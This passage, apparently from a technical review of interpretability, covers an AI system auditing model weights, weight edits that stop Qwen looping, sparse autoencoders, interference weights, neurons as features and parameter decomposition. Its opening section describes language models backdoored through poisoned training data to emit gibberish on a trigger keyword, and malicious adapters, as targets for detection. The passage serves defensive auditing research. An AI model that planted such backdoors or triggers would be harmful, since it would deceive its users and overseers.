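The most useful application would be to find a dangerous behaviour in a model without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this on two language models with 190 million weights each. One had learned from poisoned training data to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra had to identify the poisoned model by reading the weights as text, without running any code.

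When the poison was mixed in throughout training, Astra was right in all 10 attempts, but it never found the trigger keyword. It noticed that a few rare tokens had well-trained vectors in one model but looked untouched in the other, and it named these tokens as the trigger, probably wrongly. The gibberish that the trigger causes contained tokens from the whole vocabulary, including the rare ones, so Astra had most likely found traces of that output.

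Astra did worse when the poisoning happened in a short extra round of training at the end. It was right in 7 of 10 attempts, and coin flips would do at least that well about one time in six. It usually reported, incorrectly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop early.

The researchers also tested Astra on adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Given two adapters, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 tests, compared with the 16 expected from guessing. But all of these tests used the same four adapters, and Astra couldn't identify what the malicious ones did. When the bad behaviour appeared only in response to a keyword, Astra was right in 30 of 64 tests and never identified the keyword or the behaviour. An auditor could use results like those from the first set of tests to decide which model to examine first, but not to learn what is wrong with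 it.

### Repairing a model by editing its weights

Someone who knows what is wrong with a network may be able to correct it without reading the whole network. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the mathematics of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training the model. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

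Qwen kept repeating itself and hit the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the MATH-500 problems. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text makes progress and the other loops. Astra ran the texts through Qwen and averaged the residual stream for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u.

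The columns wⱼ of an MLP layer's last matrix W are the vectors its units write to the residual stream, each multiplied by the unit's activation hⱼ. The product u·wⱼ measures how far a column pushes the stream towards looping. Astra replaced the column with

wⱼ − α·(u·wⱼ)·u

Setting α = 1 removes the column's component along u. Setting α = 6 changes that component from a to −5a, which pushes the model away from looping.

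The original model solved about 9% of the practice problems. Applying α = 1 to every column in layers 15 and 19 raised this to 33%, while a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version used α = 6 on 64 columns per layer and reached 55%. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

The edit helped Qwen by reducing its looping and taught it no mathematics. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell to 33%, and Qwen's score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21% to 62%. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, the MATH-500 score went from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The Qwen result comes from a single attempt, and Maier notes that another attempt with half as many trial runs reached only 14.1%.

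The MIT post described this as a model "natively" reading and editing weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that this conflates two abilities. Astra worked from raw numbers alone only with networks of up to 172,000 weights. With Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems and texts. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, the attempt took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage. Honnibal says human engineers do this kind of work all the time, but that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at it.

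The method was also familiar. Let v contain one number per column, −α·(u·wⱼ) for the edited columns and 0 for the rest. The edited layer then computes

(W + u·vᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)·u

which is the old output plus some amount of u. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, therefore classify the edit as activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, had already shown that changes to weights and changes to activations are equivalent to a first approximation. For this edit the two are exactly equal.

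Barry noticed that the equation makes the search for v a linear program, a standard optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The constraints require v·h to be clearly negative when Qwen is looping and close to 0 when it is making progress. Some constraints conflict, so the program allows violations but penalizes them. The solver looks for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most columns unchanged. Each run took about a minute, whereas Astra had spent about 8 hours choosing v by trial and error.

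| Version of Qwen | Weights changed | MATH-500 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

For the last row, a simple repetition detector sorted Qwen's own outputs into looping and productive parts, so no language model helped find the direction. The scores differ slightly from the MIT figures because Barry reran the tests. His method still relies on some of Astra's work, since it uses the two layers Astra chose and starts from the diagnosis that looping was the problem, though the MIT researchers had already mentioned looping as a possibility in their prompt.

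The name "loop direction" has better support than LARQL's labels, because pushing against that direction reduces looping, while pushing against a random direction does little. But the name covers only one direction in two layers of a trained model with 800 million weights. Neither Astra's work nor the linear program required knowing how Qwen solves a mathematics problem once it stops looping.

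## Features, circuits and the connections between them

Storing all of Qwen in symbolic form, rather than naming one direction in it, would require names for all the parts that matter and a list of how they affect each other. Research on features and circuits offers candidates for both. Features would be the nodes of a graph, and virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one feature on another, would be its edges. A circuit would be a small region of the graph that does one job.

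### Finding the nodes

Because of superposition, a single coordinate of a network's activations tells a reader little. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find the features' directions. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(E·x + c)
x̂ = D·f

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases c to make this quantity small:

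|x − x̂|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part penalizes active features, so that only a few are on for any one input. The columns of D need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and scaling up D, without turning any features off. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. To name a feature, researchers usually look at the texts where it is most active.

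An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder has the same two matrices, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each of its features therefore has one input direction and one output direction, and together the features can replace the layer. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses transcoders to replace every attention and MLP component of GPT-2. Attention needs separate transcoders for its queries, keys and values because it moves information between positions. About 10 to 20 query or key features are active for each token.

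The replacement is never perfect, and small errors can make the model's predictions much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. A graph of the whole model needs autoencoders or transcoders in many layers, which may do further damage. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the point, but replied that prediction errors are hard to convert accurately into computing power.

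Researchers can add back whatever the transcoder missed as an error term, so that the combined model gives exactly the same output as the original. But the error term has no name or meaning, and calculating it requires running the original layer, so the graph of features can't replace the weights on its own.

The fact that a feature looks meaningful is also weak evidence that the network learned it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They compare this to an experiment in which a brain scanner seemed to detect a dead salmon's responses to photographs of people. They advise testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

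### One prompt or every prompt

If feature i writes the direction dᵢ to the residual stream and a later feature j reads the direction eⱼ, the virtual weight from i to j is the dot product eⱼ · dᵢ. This weight is the same for every input.

An attribution graph, by contrast, describes a single prompt and contains only the features active on it. Each edge shows how much one feature contributed to another, calculated as the virtual weight multiplied by the source feature's activation. If attention carries the effect from one position to another, the calculation also uses the attention weights from that prompt.

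In the exclusive-or network, the attribution graph for (0,1) is the path from x2 through h1 to y, with a contribution of 1 at each step. It leaves out h2, which is inactive for this input, so someone who knew only this graph would probably expect an output of 2 for (1,1). The Node and Edge tables, however, hold for all inputs, and anyone can calculate every attribution graph from them. Because a collection of attribution graphs records only particular runs, a stored form of the weights would have to be a global graph, whose edges are the same for every input.

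Even so, Anthropic's interpretability researchers chose to work with attribution graphs. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) says the main reason was to avoid interference weights. Most features are inactive on a single prompt, so most of the interference between them has no effect and drops out of the attribution graph, whereas a global graph contains all of it.

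### Three features in two dimensions

A very small network is enough to show where interference weights come from. Suppose a network has to copy three features, but has only two numbers in which to hold them on the way. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with angles of 120 degrees between them:

w1 = (1, 0)
w2 = (−1/2, √3/2)
w3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, and then reads each feature back by multiplying the sum by that feature's direction. The virtual weights are the products of the directions with each other:

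```
          from 1   from 2   from 3
to 1        1       -1/2     -1/2
to 2      -1/2        1      -1/2
to 3      -1/2      -1/2       1
```

The task requires only the three 1s. The other six weights exist because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, but a reader of this table might conclude that the task requires the features to inhibit each other.

A ReLU after the last step hides much of the interference:

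| Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 0, −3/4 | 3/4, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, the copy is perfect. If two are equally active, the ReLU keeps the third at 0, but the two active ones come out at half strength. A feature half as strong as another disappears, and three equally active features cancel out. A bias of 1/2 would correct the second row, but the network would then output 1/2 for all three features when none is active. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely active together.

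Interference can also be positive, in which case a ReLU doesn't remove it. Olah and colleagues found that some of their networks arrange five features in a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Each feature has a virtual weight of about 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two features. A bias of −0.31 stops a single active feature from switching on its neighbours, but it also reduces that feature's own output from 1 to 0.69.

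Deleting the six unwanted weights from the table leaves an easily read rule, "copy each feature". But the rule predicts 1, 1, 0 for the second row, where the network gives 1/2, 1/2, 0. A description without interference is closer to what the network was trained to do, but less accurate about what it does. Olah and colleagues think such a description may be enough for questions about whether a model's goals are safe, though they aren't fully convinced. They mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network, and someone studying those would need to keep interference in the description.

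### Telling the two apart

Olah and colleagues studied a network of the same form as the example, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), but with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The wanted weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network did not predict the corresponding weights in the other.

In that network, the wanted weights are also mostly larger than the rest, so a reader could ignore small ones. This stops working when the task is more complicated than copying. In another experiment, the network had to apply a random pattern of connections to 128 features in 16 dimensions. Some of the wanted connections were weak, and the interference weights were often just as large.

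Olah and colleagues therefore consider two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with the weight in an ideal network that has enough dimensions for all its features. In the example with three features, the difference is −1/2 for each of the six unwanted weights and 0 for the others. The other definition depends on whether removing a weight would increase the network's errors. Removing the weight from feature 1 to feature 2 changes nothing when only one feature is active and corrects feature 2 when both are, so the weight is harmful. The two definitions can give different results because one interference weight may cancel another.

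Both take a lot of computation to apply. A dictionary of ten million features has 100 trillion pairs, and the researchers worry that large models will eventually need billions of features.

They also found that wanted connections can share a weight. Suppose two features have to be doubled and never occur together. A network can hold one as a positive number and the other as a negative number in the same place, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. That weight corresponds to two edges in the global graph.

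### Interference in a trained transformer

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers applied the second definition to a language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. It has no biases and no layer normalization, so the matrices along each path multiply out to fixed numbers, as they do in the translation into D-RASP. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the 1,024 MLP units. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are scores (logits) for the 4,096 tokens. Multiplying everything out gives these virtual weights:

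| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position → output score | 21 million |
| Current token or position → feature | 21 million |
| Feature → output score | 17 million |
| Attended token or position → output score, for each of 4 heads | 84 million |
| Attended token or position → feature, for each of 4 heads | 84 million |
| Match between two tokens or positions, for each of 4 heads | 105 million |

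The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's error term added, this graph gives the same output as the transformer. However, all the connections pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so the virtual weights can't vary independently. Deleting one edge from the graph has an effect that no edit to the original parameters can reproduce. This seriously limits attempts to correct a model by editing its symbolic form.

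The researchers illustrate interference with the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

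The output with the largest virtual weight from "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection doesn't involve a transcoder, so poorly chosen features can't explain it. To identify such weights, the researchers measure two quantities.

*Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities change when someone removes the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of token j, it is

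½ · w² · average of s² · pⱼ · (1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activation of the source, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. A large weight can have a low effectiveness if its target is always implausible. With s = 1, for example, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 500 times as much.

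*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when someone removes the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, measured in nats. For a weight from the current token, with s = 1, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − pⱼ · (1 − e^(−w)))

plus w if token j is the correct one. The logarithm is negative for any positive w. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", removing its weight always lowers the loss, so the weight is harmful. It does little damage, though, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

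Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals. Some features don't need sorting, such as one for Chinese text whose largest weights already lead to the beginnings of Chinese characters. Sorting only partly helps with a feature for the ends of French and other European words, whose largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. It moves these weights down, but other harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

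Another feature shows that the largest weights can mislead. It is strongly active only on line breaks within computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and the weight from the line-break token is small. The position weights have little net effect because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. The most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and other white space. Attention to nearby code raises the feature's activation on both line breaks and spaces, and the negative weights keep it inactive on spaces. The researchers could determine this only by comparing the effects of the direct weights and of attention on actual texts.

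### How much of the graph matters

Many edges can be removed without raising the loss much. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raises the loss by 0.01 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 1%. Removing 85% raises the loss by a little under 0.1 nats. For comparison, the full model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

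But 15% of 331 million is 50 million weights, about 17 times as many as the original model has. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number, makes the model's predictions much worse.

A better method of choosing weights probably wouldn't change this much. The researchers tested 7,765 randomly chosen weights and found that 47.6% were helpful on average. Even if only statistically clear cases count, tens of millions of the 331 million weights are helpful. But about 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% supply 99%, assuming that the effects of separate removals add up. That 2.4% is 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. A graph that large might be acceptable if each edge were easy to understand, but it would describe only a one-layer model that writes very poorly.

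The researchers attribute the many connections to the choice of nodes. A model that needs many connections between individual tokens might need few between groups of tokens. For example, if 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 begin them, a single edge between the two groups could replace a million edges between individual tokens. Nobody has yet found a set of nodes that makes this model sparse. Splitting the weight matrices into simple parts wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because those parts also interact through the residual stream, where they can interfere with each other.

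### Are neurons already good nodes?

Autoencoders and transcoders would be unnecessary if the network's own MLP units, or neurons, were already readable. Most researchers had given up on neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence and blamed superposition too readily. He had helped produce some of that evidence.

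The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early network for recognizing images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a newsroomamerica.com summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives Goodfire researcher Cammarata's new explanation, that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another well-known case, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

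He also retrained the network with more recent improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Over a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car. Superposition would instead lead one to expect smaller networks to pack unrelated things into the same neuron.

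For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

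The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLP blocks called experts and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neurons for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, judging by the neurons that drove them and those that used their output.

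Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given only the description, a model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched each neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The second test is more demanding because a description such as "American states" would easily separate a Colorado neuron's texts from random ones, but would predict the wrong activations for texts about Utah. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

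### Replies to Goodfire

The first reactions to the essay were mixed. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

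One later reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share shrinks, so the number needed rises from 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The number matters more than the share to someone who wants to read the whole computation behind one token.

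In the reply, inneratom-ai also qualifies Goodfire's figure. The Qwen model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, about 18% of active neurons remained under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. This is still a small part of the model, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research group Transluce with showing that neuron circuits can be small and faithful.

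The best independent support for neurons comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, but most of them were related to the fact.

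*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons are useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained directions did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

All these results depend on the texts researchers choose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, and asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on these, just as a recovered program can fail on inputs outside its test set.

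*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that a label that fits a direction at one strength can be wrong at another strength or when the direction is combined with others. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it to the activations. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. He optimized the vectors for this purpose, so the experiments don't show that features or neurons normally behave this way. A neuron writes a fixed direction at varying strength, so its label needs to be checked at different strengths and in different combinations, as an autoencoder feature's does.

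Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. She expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. In the one-layer model, for example, 1,024 neurons and 4,096 token vectors share the stream's 256 dimensions. If Linsefors is right, neurons could serve as the nodes of a symbolic graph, without a transcoder or an error term. But the edges would still be virtual weights that pass through the stream, including some like the one from "IN" to "utions".

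## Splitting weight matrices into simple parts

Deleting an edge from a graph of virtual weights can have an effect that no edit to the original network would produce. Parameter decomposition avoids this by writing the weights themselves as a sum of simple parts. It looks for a split in which only a few parts matter for any one input. Each part is a set of weights, so any combination of parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

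The simplest kind of part is a subcomponent, a rank-one piece of a weight matrix. It reads one direction, v, and writes another, u, so it turns an input x into

(v · x) · u

The first-layer matrix of the exclusive-or network consists of four 1s, so it is a single subcomponent with u = v = (1, 1). It adds x1 and x2 and sends the sum to both hidden units. Most matrices need more than one subcomponent, and these can be chosen in many ways.

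### One matrix, many splits

Take the 2 × 2 matrix that multiplies everything by 1.5. The three directions from the earlier example of superposition, 120 degrees apart, give three subcomponents that add up to it exactly:

```
  w1·w1ᵀ          w2·w2ᵀ              w3·w3ᵀ

| 1  0 |     |  1/4   -√3/4 |     | 1/4   √3/4 |     | 1.5   0  |
| 0  0 |  +  | -√3/4    3/4 |  +  | √3/4   3/4 |  =  |  0   1.5 |
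```

Two subcomponents are also enough, one that multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 1.5 and one that does the same for the vertical coordinate. Any other pair of perpendicular directions would work just as well. There is no basis in the matrix's four numbers for choosing any of these splits over the others.

Matrices from trained networks can also be split exactly in more than one way. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split an MLP matrix from GPT-2 small in two ways. One used the singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, and the other used random perpendicular write directions. Both splits reproduced the matrix exactly, so choosing between them requires further information, such as which inputs reach the matrix and what the rest of the network does with its output.

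### How VPD chooses a split

Two methods from 2025 introduced most of the ideas, mainly on toy models. In the first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), each part spans all the weights and so takes up as much memory as the whole network. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), therefore switched to rank-one pieces of single matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., April 2026) extended SPD to a complete small language model. The new method, from work led by Goodfire, is called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD).

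VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁·v₁ᵀ + u₂·v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

and learns the directions by training. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss, so the sum is always exact.

A second network then estimates the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every position in a text. An importance of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means removing it there would not change the model's output. The importance network is a transformer that takes all the original model's activations as input. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the original model has. Nobody has tried to interpret the importance network.

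To test the estimates, VPD runs the model with each subcomponent multiplied by a strength

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength at all. The remainder always has an importance of 0. If the estimates are right, the model's output should stay the same whatever values r takes.

Nobody can check every combination, so VPD chooses the values of r in two ways. The stochastic method, which comes from SPD, draws them at random. The adversarial method searches for the values that change the output most by repeatedly adjusting r in the direction that increases the change.

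Testing subcomponents at random strengths can miss serious errors. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unimportant each change a score by 0.1, half raising it and half lowering it. With all of them on, the changes cancel. Setting each to a random strength typically leaves an error of about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that lower the score leaves an error of 5.

The same example explains why Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness either. In a network with superposition, many unused circuits add a little noise of this kind, and an unrestricted adversary could make any of them look important. They therefore evaluate a decomposition with an adversary that must use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts. It can exploit systematic errors, but not the noise in a single text.

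Training adds up five losses:

| Loss | What it keeps small |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output when r is as harmful as possible |
| Importance | Total importance of the subcomponents at each position |
| Frequency | Importance of subcomponents that many positions need |
| Remainder | Size of Δ |

The matrix that multiplies by 1.5 shows the purpose of the frequency loss. Suppose its inputs are the directions w1, w2 and w3, each equally often, and the rest of the network only checks which of them has a positive dot product with the output. Both splits then need just one subcomponent per input, and the others can have any strength, so the importance loss is the same for both. But the split with two subcomponents needs the vertical one for both w2, which points up, and w3, which points down, so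 that subcomponent is important for two thirds of the inputs. The frequency loss is lower for the split with three because none of its subcomponents is important for more than a third of the inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when their reading was positive and one when it was negative. The researchers aren't confident that the frequency loss is the best remedy, and they say the field lacks a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

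### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues reject the weaker test of removing all the unimportant parts together and checking that the output stays the same, because a lookup table can pass it. Someone who doesn't know how the network works could invent a separate part for each training input, have it give the right output for that input, and call it important only there. They could then add a final part to make the sum equal to the original weights.

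The one-weight network y = 2x shows how a lookup table can fail the stricter test. If the data contains only the inputs 1 and 3, the table splits the weight of 2 into a part of 2 for the input 1, another part of 2 for the input 3, and a leftover part of −2. Each input gets the right output, 2 or 6, when only its own part is switched on. But the part for the input 3 is supposed to be irrelevant to the input 1, so leaving it on should not change the output. The decomposition fails the test because the output becomes 4 instead of 2. A single part of 2 that serves both inputs passes the test.

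The stricter test also lets people combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output for one text and another set explains the output for a second, a network with both sets should still handle both texts. Separate explanations could then gradually add up to an explanation of the whole model, which attribution graphs for single prompts don't guarantee.

There is some evidence that the test has the intended effect. Transcoders tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones when they have room for more features. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged a transcoder from about 4,000 to 32,000 features per layer, 57% of the features in the smaller one had more than one match in the larger one. When VPD had eight times as many subcomponents available, only 2.7% of those in the smaller decomposition had more than one match. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500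 and 7,000 throughout.

### A small language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices that VPD splits. They did not split the vocabulary matrices. VPD used 9,972 of its 38,912 available subcomponents, counting those whose average importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, 205 of them had an importance above 0.

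Each subcomponent consists of two directions, which together contain 1,536 or 3,840 numbers. All 9,972 subcomponents therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so they are not much more compact than the original matrices. The gain is at each position, where the 205 subcomponents needed contain at most 790,000 numbers.

How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on which of them are on:

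| Version of the model, without the remainder | Loss | Original's training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column uses the same measure as Bushnaq's 2024 criticism of sparse autoencoders. The loss of quality is severe here too, since the 205 subcomponents predict text about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. But these versions simplify all 24 matrices at once, while the 10% that Bushnaq and colleagues cite for GPT-4 is for replacing a single layer with an autoencoder. They also warn that such percentages are hard to compare between models.

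The results against a determined adversary are worse. The researchers let it adjust the strengths of the unimportant subcomponents for more and more steps, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones:

| Adversarial steps | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the model does far worse than guessing. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations, but they expect that a better method could achieve much more.

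### Readable roles

Many subcomponents respond to a recognizable kind of text. In the second layer's attention, one responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to words about position in time. To measure this more systematically, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way.

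The subcomponents of attention layers are the more novel result because they can span several heads. Language models usually have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produce that behaviour across several heads of the same layer. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Studying the heads one by one would make this single mechanism look like several similar ones.

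Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with key subcomponents for "it" and "there", and together they detect phrases like "it seems" and "there is". The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The comparison with transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD increased the loss less than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active parts. But ordinary transcoders are trained to imitate each layer's output, while VPD is trained to preserve the whole model's output. Transcoders trained for the same goal as VPD did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for. One version raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

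However, these transcoders failed under other conditions. Those trained on each layer's original input raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their input already contained errors from earlier transcoders. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. This favours VPD as a description of the layers themselves, because a faithful copy of a layer should work under the same conditions as the layer.

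### Why "her" follows "The princess lost"

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents needed for this prediction, again testing the rest with an adversary. The resulting attribution graph has 150 subcomponents, and two pathways contribute most to the prediction.

One pathway starts at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to the word. The last attention layer then copies information about the word's gender to the position of "lost". Removing the final subcomponent of this pathway from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts at "lost", where the third MLP layer detects a verb and makes pronouns more likely.

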